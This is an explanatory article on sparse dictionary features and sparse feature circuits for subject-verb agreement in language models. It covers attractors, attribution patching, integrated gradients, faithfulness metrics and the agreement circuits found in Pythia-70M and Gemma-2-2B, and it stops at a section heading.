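# Sparse dictionary features and feature circuits for agreement and syntax in language models

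## Agreement, dictionary features and circuits

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It learns from text alone, yet it mostly produces grammatical sentences. One way to find out how is to use sparse dictionaries, which came into wide use in 2023. These are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features, many of which people can label. Since 2024, researchers have used them to study syntax, especially the English rule that a verb agrees in number with its subject.

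### Why the nearest noun gives the wrong verb

A present-tense English verb in the third person has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. The verb agrees with the head of the subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase modifies. Agreement is harder to work out when other words separate the head from the verb. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a small model on fragments such as *The athlete that the managers like*, where the next word should be *does* rather than *do* because the head is *athlete*.

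The correct verb is *does*, because the head of the subject is the singular noun *athlete*. The words *that the managers like* form a relative clause, which modifies a noun that also has an understood role inside the clause (the managers like the athlete). This clause has its own plural subject, *managers*, and plural verb, *like*. Making the verb agree with either the nearest noun or the most recent subject would wrongly give *do*, because *managers* is both.

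*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the term *agreement attractor* for an intervening noun whose number is opposite to the subject's. An attractor can sit in a prepositional phrase (a preposition with its noun phrase), as in *The keys to the cabinet are*. A prepositional phrase can look almost identical to a relative clause. The next verb should agree with *toy* after *The toy of the boys*, but with *boys* after *The toy that the boys*. Only the function word differs, so the nouns and their order are not enough to determine the verb's number.

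A model can get most agreement right without using syntax, so studies of agreement deliberately include attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. Linzen and his co-authors trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. A second network that saw only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2%, so about 95% of everyday agreement needs no syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, while the nouns-only network's was 46.4%. Relative clauses were harder than other material. In sentences with one attractor, the full network's error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% if the clause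 began with a word like *that*, and 25% if it did not (*The landmarks this article lists here are*).

In that study, a network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Models have improved since. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in the property under study (here, the subject's number). A model got a pair right only if it preferred *is* after *The key to the cabinet* and *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*. After full training, ten versions of the 410-million-parameter model had a median accuracy of 91.7%, and the one-billion-parameter model reached 94.8%. The larger model's remaining errors were on items with an attractor, a distractor noun whose number differs from the subject's.

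### Where number has to travel

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$, then after layer $\ell$ the vector for a token is

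$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, stress how much this sum matters to the field: it lets researchers split the model's state into contributions from separate components.

The first part of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weight for every earlier token and copies over a weighted mixture of their contents. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It projects the token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.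 To see which verb form a model prefers after *The athlete that the managers like*, one compares the probabilities of *does* and *do* at the token *like*.

This arrangement constrains any mechanism for agreement. According to Yao and colleagues, a circuit has to recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position just before the verb, and favour the matching verb form there. Only attention can carry the number, because an MLP has no access to other tokens. In the athlete sentence, attention must carry the number of *athlete* more strongly than that of *managers*, if it carries the latter at all.

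### From neurons to dictionary features

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron, or one coordinate of the model's activations, responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the hidden layer of its MLP. One of them responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This complicates the search for neurons that store grammatical number, because labelling a polysemantic neuron "plural" would miss most of what it responds to.

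The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If most features are absent most of the time, many can share the same coordinates, each with its own direction, and rarely interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it.

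A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why training can favour a neuron that fires in several contexts, even without superposition. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, add a reason from linear algebra. Where no nonlinear function intervenes, one can rewrite the whole system in different coordinates without changing its outputs, so "noun" and "singular" need not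 each have their own axis.

All of these accounts suggest looking for directions instead of coordinates, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does exactly that. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and breaks it up as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that stays the same for every token. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. It is zero or positive, and the feature "fires" when it is above zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part that the sum fails to reconstruct. For example, the vector at *athletes* might combine a plural-noun direction, a sport direction and others, each scaled by its strength, although the features are not guaranteed to be this easy to interpret.

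An SAE is trained to rebuild $x$ with a small error, measured by its squared length, while using few active features. To limit the active features, Marks and colleagues add a penalty on the total strength of the features, while Solinsky and Pakhomov keep only the $k$ strongest on each token and set the rest to zero. The dictionary, the full set of features for one place in the model, is 64 times as large as the vector it describes in Marks and colleagues' SAEs and 32 times as large in Solinsky and Pakhomov's. Without the sparsity requirement, the extra features would not help, because the SAE could give each original coordinate its own feature and rebuild $x$ perfectly while revealing nothing. With the requirement, the SAE rebuilds $x$ imperfectly, and in Marks and colleagues' SAEs the error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance of $x$.

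A transcoder has the same design as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation, while an SAE's features describe the activations at one point in the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

Researchers train the dictionary without grammatical labels and label its features afterwards. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the usual procedure, which is to run the model over a large body of text, look at the passages where a feature fires most strongly and at the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and write down what they seem to have in common. In dictionary studies, "feature" therefore means a learned direction, whether or not it means anything. Deciding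 whether a feature deserves a label such as "plural subject" also requires an exact definition of what the label covers.

### Three kinds of grammatical category

Linguists describe a sentence in several ways. A part of speech is the class of a single word, such as noun, verb or determiner. A dependency relation is a labelled link between two words, a head and the word that depends on it. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit. The table gives the parts of speech and dependency relations for *The athlete that the managers like does yoga*.

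| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | athlete | determiner of |
| athlete | noun, singular | does | subject of |
| that | pronoun | like | object of |
| the | determiner | managers | determiner of |
| managers | noun, plural | like | subject of |
| like | verb | athlete | relative clause modifying |
| does | verb | (none) | root of the sentence |
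| yoga | noun, singular | does | object of |

The relations follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating many languages in the same way. Its *nsubj* page defines the nominal subject as the nominal that passes the grammatical tests for subjecthood and is the more agent-like participant in the clause. According to its *acl:relcl* page, the link for a relative clause runs from the head of the modified phrase to the head of the clause, here from *athlete* to *like*.

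In the sentence *The athlete that the managers like does yoga*, the constituent *The athlete that the managers like* is a noun phrase, and *she* could replace all of it. It contains the relative clause *that the managers like*, which in turn contains the noun phrase *the managers*. *Does yoga* is a verb phrase. The words *managers like does* are adjacent but do not form a constituent. Number is a property of both nouns and verbs, which some tag sets include in the part of speech and others record separately.

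Parts of speech are easier for a dictionary to capture than syntactic relations or constituents, because each word has one part of speech and features fire on individual tokens. A subject relation involves two words, and a constituent may contain a dozen, so a researcher has to decide whether the feature should fire on the noun, on the verb, or at the start or end of the phrase. Hanna and colleagues show a feature in Google's open model Gemma-2 (2B), found with the prompt *The keys on the cabinet*, that appears to fire at the ends of plural subjects. It combines number, a relation and the edge of a constituent, so it doesn't fit in any single column of the table. Language models also process text from left to right, and the words up to *The athlete* don't determine whether the noun will be a subject. In *The athlete the managers like; the coach they avoid*, it is the object of *like*. At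 that point, a subject feature could only reflect how likely the noun is to be a subject.

### What counts as a match

A feature matches a category if it fires on all members, fires only on members, and has the effect on the output expected for that category. Bricken and colleagues applied much the same tests, which they called sensitivity, specificity and downstream effect, to a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature fired most weakly and 98% where it fired strongly, so it was nearly specific to Arabic for the activations that matter most. It was less sensitive. In a handful of random examples, it did not fire on the prefix *al-*, the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired there. To test the downstream effect, the researchers set the feature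 to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse.

Arabic script is an easy case because a table of character codes defines which characters belong to it. Category membership is usually less clear. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them. Two other features cover apostrophes in contexts like *we'll* and *don't*. None of the three fires on all apostrophes, so each fails that test as a feature for the punctuation mark. But *'ll* is a shortened auxiliary verb and *n't* is a negation, so a grammarian might prefer the split to a single apostrophe feature. Whether a feature passes the test depends on the category it is compared with, and it is easy to choose that category after seeing the feature.

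Some features also fail to fire on words they should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on *short*. A second feature, specific to *short*, represented its first letter instead. When they removed the part of this second feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching the feature off no longer affected the model's spelling of the word. Training for sparsity causes this effect, because *short* always begins with S and representing both facts with one feature is sparser than using two. They found the effect in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested.

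Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, but grammatical categories are nested in the same way. Every plural noun is a noun, and *children* is always plural, so a plural feature could well fail to activate on *children* if the dictionary has a feature for that word. That failure would be poor evidence that the model lacks the information. They also found that dictionaries with very few active features per token tended to have features that were rarely wrong but missed many members, while denser dictionaries had the opposite problem. Results on the first two tests therefore depend partly on how many active features per token the researcher chose.

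Testing whether a feature fires only on members of a category requires examples that almost belong to it but don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say that a grammatical feature should track its grammatical contrast even when the words change. A supposed plural feature that fires on *managers* might instead be a feature for a final *-s*. If so, it should also fire on the singular verb *likes* but not on the plural noun *men*.

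Only the third test shows whether the model uses a feature for agreement. Suppose a feature for plural subjects fires on both nouns in *The athletes that the managers like*. Switching it off at *athletes* should make *does* more likely after *like*. Switching it off at *managers* should make *likes* more likely right after *managers* but barely change the later choice between *do* and *does*. Features can do well on the first two tests and fail this one. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in the smallest Pythia model, Pythia-70M, more features fire on plural nouns than affect the verb.

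Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two ways this evidence can mislead. An edit can change the output through a route that the model does not normally use, so that a successful intervention points to the wrong mechanism. The model can also have a spare route, so that switching off a feature that takes part in the computation seems to have no effect. A failure on the third test is therefore stronger evidence if the researcher has looked for spare routes first.

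### Two questions about a circuit

Even a perfectly matched feature does not explain how the model ranks *does* above *do*. That explanation requires a circuit, a subset of the model's nodes and connections that researchers propose as the source of the behaviour. The nodes here are features at particular places in the model, and the connections are the influence of earlier features on later ones. Marks and colleagues also include the errors $\varepsilon(x)$ as nodes, because what a dictionary fails to reconstruct may still affect the choice of verb. They select nodes by how much the output changes when a node takes the value it has on the other prompt of a minimal pair. They score the circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is held at its average value.

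Every study of syntax with these tools raises the questions of whether the features match the categories that linguists use and how much of the model's behaviour the circuits built from them explain. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate the corresponding claims in their survey because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A circuit could consist entirely of clean features for plural nouns and clause boundaries while nodes outside it account for most of the preference for *does*. Another circuit could preserve nearly all of that preference but rely on large error nodes and features tied to particular words, in which case it would describe the model accurately but English grammar poorly.

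## How a sparse feature circuit is computed and scored

The standard method for computing and scoring sparse feature circuits comes from Marks and colleagues, and other researchers have adopted parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts and scoring for circuits made of neurons.

### Minimal pairs and the score

Each minimal pair has a clean prompt, which the model runs on, and a patch prompt, which supplies replacement values. Marks and colleagues adapted four templates from Finlayson and colleagues (2021), keeping only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token in Pythia.

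| Template | Clean prompt | Patch prompt | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

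The score $m$ is the log probability of the verb that suits the patch prompt minus the log probability of the verb that suits the clean prompt. For the pair *The teacher* and *The teachers*, that is

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x).$$

At $m = 0$ the two verbs are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of *are* against *is* by about 2.7. Multiplying both verbs' probabilities by the same factor leaves $m$ unchanged, so $m$ measures only the choice between singular and plural. A model that puts 99% of its probability on other words can have the same $m$ as one that puts most of its probability on these two verbs.

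### Features and errors as parts of the model

An SAE normally only describes a model's activations, but to trace a circuit, Marks and colleagues make the SAE's terms part of the model's computation. Wherever they have a dictionary, they replace the activation $x$ with the sum of its weighted features, the constant and the error. This sum equals $x$, so the model's output does not change, but researchers can now overwrite each feature strength and each error, or differentiate with respect to it. An error node is much coarser than a feature node because it is a whole vector rather than a single strength.

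Marks and colleagues trained 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Each layer has one dictionary for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream, and the remaining dictionary is for the token embeddings. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so there are over 620,000 features per token. The average numbers of active features they report for each dictionary add up to about 1,900 per token, or about 11,000 for a six-token prompt such as *The athlete that the managers like*.

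### The effect of one node

The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect, the change in the score when the model runs on the clean prompt with that one node set to its value from the patch prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The word *do* marks an intervention. For example, the model runs on *The teacher* with its plural-noun feature set to the strength it has on *The teachers*, and all later layers recompute their values from there. If $m$ rises by 0.8, the odds of *are* grow by a factor of about 2.2.

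Under this definition, a feature with the same strength on both prompts has an indirect effect of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. A feature that only marks the word *that* would therefore not be included in a circuit for number. Any clause-boundary feature in such a circuit must differ in strength between the singular and plural prompts on at least some pairs.

Indirect effects also don't add up to the model's total preference. If the number signal passes through five nodes in a row, patching any one of them can produce the full change, so all five get the full score. Large individual effects therefore don't measure how much of the behaviour the nodes explain together, and the circuit needs a separate test.

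Computing the effect exactly takes one run of the model for each node and each pair, which is slow even for Pythia-70M and infeasible for large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Estimating effects from gradients

The gradient of $m$ with respect to a node is the rate at which the score changes as the node's value changes. Attribution patching measures this rate on the clean prompt and multiplies it by the distance the node has to move:

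$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the node values, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes. The gradient with respect to a feature is the gradient with respect to the full activation, projected onto the feature's direction $v_i$, so it is defined even for a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt.

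Marks and colleagues compute the error by subtracting the reconstruction from $x$, then treat it as a constant when taking gradients. Otherwise, any change a feature made to the reconstruction would be cancelled by an opposite change in the error, so the activation would stay the same and every feature's gradient would be zero. Treating the error as a constant also cuts the gradient's path to earlier layers, so they restore it by copying the gradient at the reconstruction onto $x$.

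Attribution patching assumes that the rate stays the same all the way from the clean value to the patch value. Integrated gradients drops this assumption and averages the gradient over several points in between:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

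Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running over 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9.

In an invented example, a plural-noun feature has strength 0 on *The teacher* and 2 on *The teachers*, and the gradient rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.6 as the strength goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is the average gradient times the change in strength, $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. Attribution patching uses only the starting gradient and gives $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, half the true value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at ten strengths, from 2 down to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. These gradients run from 0.6 to 0.24 and average 0.42, so the estimate is $0.42 \times 2 = 0.84$.

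The result overshoots slightly because the ten points include the patch value but not the clean value. Arora and colleagues write the sum with the clean value included and the patch value left out, which would give 0.76 here. With 100 steps the original formula gives 0.804, so the choice of end matters little with enough steps.

Integrated gradients takes more compute because a node and any node downstream of it need separate runs. The extra compute grows with the number of steps and the number of sequential stages in the model. Arora and colleagues point out that several different methods go by this name. Marks and colleagues gradually change the node's own value and keep the prompt fixed, which matches the definition of the indirect effect. A common alternative gradually moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, which changes activations throughout the model. Arora and colleagues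 get better results with relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass.

### Where attribution patching fails

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts from the relative-clause template. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients for their circuits. These early effects matter for agreement because a noun's number is already available from the word itself, and a circuit without its early nodes would omit the first steps of the computation.

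Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important node. First, the node may feed a function that is flat at the clean value but steep further away. This happens when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a tiny change has almost no effect but a large one would shift the head's attention elsewhere. Second, the node may affect the output in opposite directions through two routes. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero. They advise ranking the nodes by their estimates and then running actual patching on the top ones. This catches nodes whose estimates are too high, but a node whose estimate is far too low still won't be patched.

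Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to the network outside the patched component. They compared how fast the gradient changes for the whole network with how fast it changes at the patched component alone. The rate for the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). This fits the failures in Pythia's early layers, since nodes there have the most computation ahead of them, though Zhang and Wang did not measure SAE features. Their remedy adds a second-order term, which is half the rate at which the gradient changes times the squared distance. In the invented example, this term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.4$, which brings the estimate to exactly 0.8. The estimate is exact only because the gradient in that example changes at a constant rate.

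### From effects to a circuit

Marks and colleagues typically estimate each node's effect on a sample of 100 pairs and average the results, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. They define $m$ so that the sign of a feature's effect is consistent across pairs. If the clean prompt is singular, patching switches the plural feature on, and $m$ increases when the plural verb becomes more likely relative to the singular one. If the clean prompt is plural, patching switches the feature off, and $m$ increases when the singular verb becomes relatively more likely. A plural feature that promotes plural verbs therefore has a positive effect in both cases.

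When averaging effects over prompts from a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. In *The athlete that the managers like*, a plural feature at the second token concerns the subject, while the same feature at the fifth concerns the attractor. A circuit that merged them could not show how the model tells the two nouns apart. Keeping them separate works only because all prompts in a template have the same kind of word at each position. For ordinary text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions in each prompt before averaging over prompts.

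A node enters the circuit if the absolute value of its average effect exceeds a threshold $T_N$, so nodes that push towards the wrong verb can enter too. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, $T_N$ is 0.1, a change of about 10% in the odds. For other templates and for Gemma-2-2B, the thresholds range from 0.073 to 0.5. Marks and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand to keep the number of nodes small enough to label, so the sizes of these circuits are not comparable.

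Averaging also favours general features over narrow ones. Suppose a feature fires only on *athlete* and shifts the score by 1 whenever it does. If *athlete* is the subject in 5 of 100 pairs, the feature's average effect is 0.05 and it drops out, while a plural feature with an effect of 0.2 on every pair stays in. A circuit full of broad grammatical features is therefore partly a result of averaging, so it is weak evidence that the model has no word-specific routes. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. Kramár and colleagues reduce that problem by taking absolute values before averaging.

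### Edges and the paths they leave out

The connections need an effect of their own. Take an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$. Marks and colleagues define the weight of the edge as the change in $m$ when $d$ takes the value it would have if $u$ had its patch value and every node between them kept its clean value. Holding the nodes in between fixed removes the influence that reaches $d$ through them. The estimate is a product of three factors:

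$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m\big|_{d_{\text{clean}}}\;\nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\,d\,\big|_{u_{\text{clean}}}\;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

From right to left, these are how far $u$ moves, how much $d$ responds directly to $u$, and how much the score responds to $d$. $M$ is the set of nodes between $u$ and $d$, and "stop" means that the backward pass treats those nodes as constants.

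In another invented example, a plural-noun feature $u$ rises by 2. Each unit of $u$ raises a plural-verb feature $d$ by 0.5 directly and a third feature $w$ by 1. Each unit of $w$ raises $d$ by 0.3, and each unit of $d$ raises the score by 0.4. The weight of the edge from $u$ to $d$ is then $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.4$. Without the stop it would be 0.64, and the extra 0.24 would be counted twice, because it is also the weight of the edge from $w$ to $d$.

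The definition also rules out edges that skip a layer of the residual stream. The features, constant and error at one layer make up the whole vector, so holding them fixed blocks all influence from earlier layers. A number signal that the model only carries forward therefore appears as a chain of nodes.

An edge stays in the circuit if its absolute weight exceeds a second threshold $T_E$, which is about a tenth of $T_N$ in the published agreement circuits. The edge-weight formula takes both gradients at clean values, as attribution patching does, so the weights are subject to the same errors that led Marks and colleagues to prefer integrated gradients for the nodes.

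### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues run the model on held-out pairs and mean-ablate every node outside $C$, replacing its value with its average over the dataset. Let $m(C)$ be the average score in that condition, $m(M)$ the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with all nodes ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

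The empty circuit has a faithfulness of zero. Its score, $m(\varnothing)$, measures the model's preference between the two verbs when it has only the information that all the prompts share. For instance, with invented scores of $m(M) = 3$, $m(\varnothing) = 0.2$ and $m(C) = 0.788$, faithfulness is $0.588 / 2.8 = 0.21$. This matches the faithfulness of the two small relative-clause circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand. Swapping the two verbs in $m$ doesn't change faithfulness, because it flips the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

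Completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement $M \setminus C$, which is everything outside it:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Despite the name, the ideal value is 0. It means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour alone.

The two scores need not sum to 1. If the model has two routes that can each do the whole task, a circuit containing only one of them has faithfulness 1 and completeness 1. If the task requires a chain of ten nodes and the circuit contains three of them, both scores can be 0, because neither part works without the other. Including a single bottleneck is therefore enough to bring completeness near 0, even when faithfulness is also low.

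These tests don't cover every part of a circuit. Marks and colleagues leave out the first third of the circuit, so scoring in Pythia-70M starts at layer 2. They do this because early nodes mostly respond to particular words, and the held-out prompts contain different words. The score also doesn't test the edges, because the tests change only nodes outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend ablating edges to test any circuit specified as a set of edges. Arora and colleagues do so for neurons.

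The score is also a ratio of averages, so a circuit that recovers none of the preference on half the prompts and twice the preference on the other half can still score 1. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like *When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for*. The circuit matched the full model on average but was far off on many individual prompts. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead gave substantially higher scores.

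### What ablation leaves in place

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the dataset. In the relative-clause template, the third token is always *that* and the next is always a verb. Marks and colleagues average each node separately at each token position, so the average at the third token still carries the information that a relative clause has begun. A circuit can therefore reach a faithfulness of 1 without any node that detects relative clauses, as long as it supplies the subject's grammatical number. If they averaged over all positions together, the third token would lose most of the information about the relative clause, and the circuit would have to supply it.

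Setting nodes to zero also removes their constant part, so the circuit has to contain everything the model needs to function at all. Marks and colleagues use zeros when they have single prompts instead of pairs, replacing $a_{\text{patch}}$ with 0 in the formulas.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which edges belong to a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of preceding characters that are *x*. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so the edge is superfluous when its values are replaced with those from another input but essential when they are replaced with zeros. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model because the ablation they used defined a different circuit from the one in the answer key. Once the two matched, all three methods recovered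 the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues therefore treat the ablation as part of the task's definition.

For the GPT-2 circuit, the original test gave a faithfulness of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes, at the same token positions, raised the median well above 100%. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. A faithfulness of 0.21 or 0.9 can therefore be interpreted only alongside the procedure that produced it. Comparisons under one procedure are more reliable. In a setting without minimal pairs, Arora and colleagues found the same ranking of neurons and SAE features whether they used zeros or averages.

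Critics of mean ablation object that a feature's average value may never occur on a real prompt. For example, if half the subjects are plural and a plural feature has strength 2 on those and 0 on the rest, its average is 1. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses this objection but still defends averages because they led to much more complete circuits than patching from other prompts. Patching made good scores easier to reach, but the circuits were less satisfying to read. Marks and colleagues use both methods, choosing nodes with values from the patch prompt and scoring them with averages.

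The circuit may change with the data and settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits found with a version of integrated gradients differ when researchers draw new examples from the same distribution, and that different templates activate distinct circuits. Subject-verb agreement is one of its three tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a more extreme difference on a number-comparison task. Taking medians instead of sums and patching instead of averages produced a circuit unlike the typical one: of all the edges found in either circuit, only 8.6% were in both. Both papers studied edges between attention heads and MLPs, so the figures do not carry over directly to dictionary features. They are still a reason to repeat the search on a second sample of pairs before drawing strong conclusions from any single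 node.

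## Agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues used their method to find two circuits small enough to label node by node, one in Pythia-70M and one in Gemma-2-2B. Both handle agreement across a relative clause, as in *The girls that the teacher sees have*, where a singular noun and its verb come between the plural subject and *have*. The first version of the paper (2024) covered only Pythia. The 2025 conference version added the Gemma circuit, which contains a group of features that the Pythia circuit lacks.

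### Sentences and dictionaries

The sentences come from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), in which Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues measured how much individual neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers contribute to agreement. They generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, using templates from an earlier study of LSTMs and adding relative clauses. Marks and colleagues kept four structures: simple sentences, agreement within a relative clause, agreement across a relative clause, and agreement across a prepositional phrase. They left out the two in which only adverbs separate the subject from the verb, as in *The father openly and deliberately avoids*.

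In all the relative clauses, the modified noun is the object of the clause's verb. These sentences are a stricter test than *The athlete that likes the managers*, where the form *likes* also shows that the athlete is singular. With an object relative clause, only the main subject noun itself shows whether it is singular or plural.

For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained their 19 dictionaries on about two billion tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. For Gemma, they used Gemma Scope, a ready-made set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. It has dictionaries of 16,384 features for the attention, the MLP and the residual stream in each of 26 layers, for a total of 78 dictionaries and almost 1.3 million features per token. They used no dictionary for Gemma's token embeddings because the only one available was experimental and had just 4,000 features. They also left some Gemma features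 unlabelled because they could not interpret them. These features fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text and can have large effects on the output.

### From *girls* to *have* in Pythia

For each model, Marks and colleagues adjusted the node threshold to get a small circuit with a faithfulness above 0.2. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21. Pythia's circuit has 86 nodes, of which 69 are features and 17 are error nodes. According to the project's website, they labelled each feature separately and then grouped the features by function.

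| Group | Token | Layers | Features | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the noun | *girls* | embeddings, 0–4 | 48 | 8 |
| Start of the modifier | *that* | 2–3 | 5 | 4 |
| End of the modifier, form of the verb | *sees* | 4–5 | 16 | 5 |

A diagram that Marks and colleagues showed in a 2025 conference talk includes labels for individual features. At the subject, several embedding features are close to single words, with labels such as "youths", "woman" and "mother", though one covers plural nouns in general. Features further up cover plural professions and animate plural nouns, many are labelled simply "plural nouns", and one near the top of the group is for plural subjects. At *that*, the labels include "tokens after plural nouns", "relative pronouns" and "prepositions and relative pronouns". At the last word of the clause, most labels describe an effect on the output, such as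 "promotes plural verb forms", and a few also mention a position, such as the end of a plural noun phrase. The diagram has no nodes on the two words in between, the second *the* and the noun inside the clause.

Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through these groups. In the direct one, features for the subject's number promote the matching verb forms regardless of the clause. The other also starts at the subject but uses the features at *that*, which they call boundary detectors, to move the number to the end of the clause. Only attention can move information between tokens, so the direct pathway must also pass through an attention layer to get from *girls* to *sees*, though it does not go through *that*. Both pathways probably arrive at the attention features in layers 4 and 5 at *sees*.

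The features at *that* must vary with the number of the subject, because a feature that only detected the word could not enter the circuit. "Boundary detector" is therefore an incomplete description of them. The group's depth fits this, since it starts in layer 2 and includes attention outputs. "Tokens after plural nouns" probably describes what these features contribute better than "relative pronouns" does.

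### Gemma's noun-phrase number trackers

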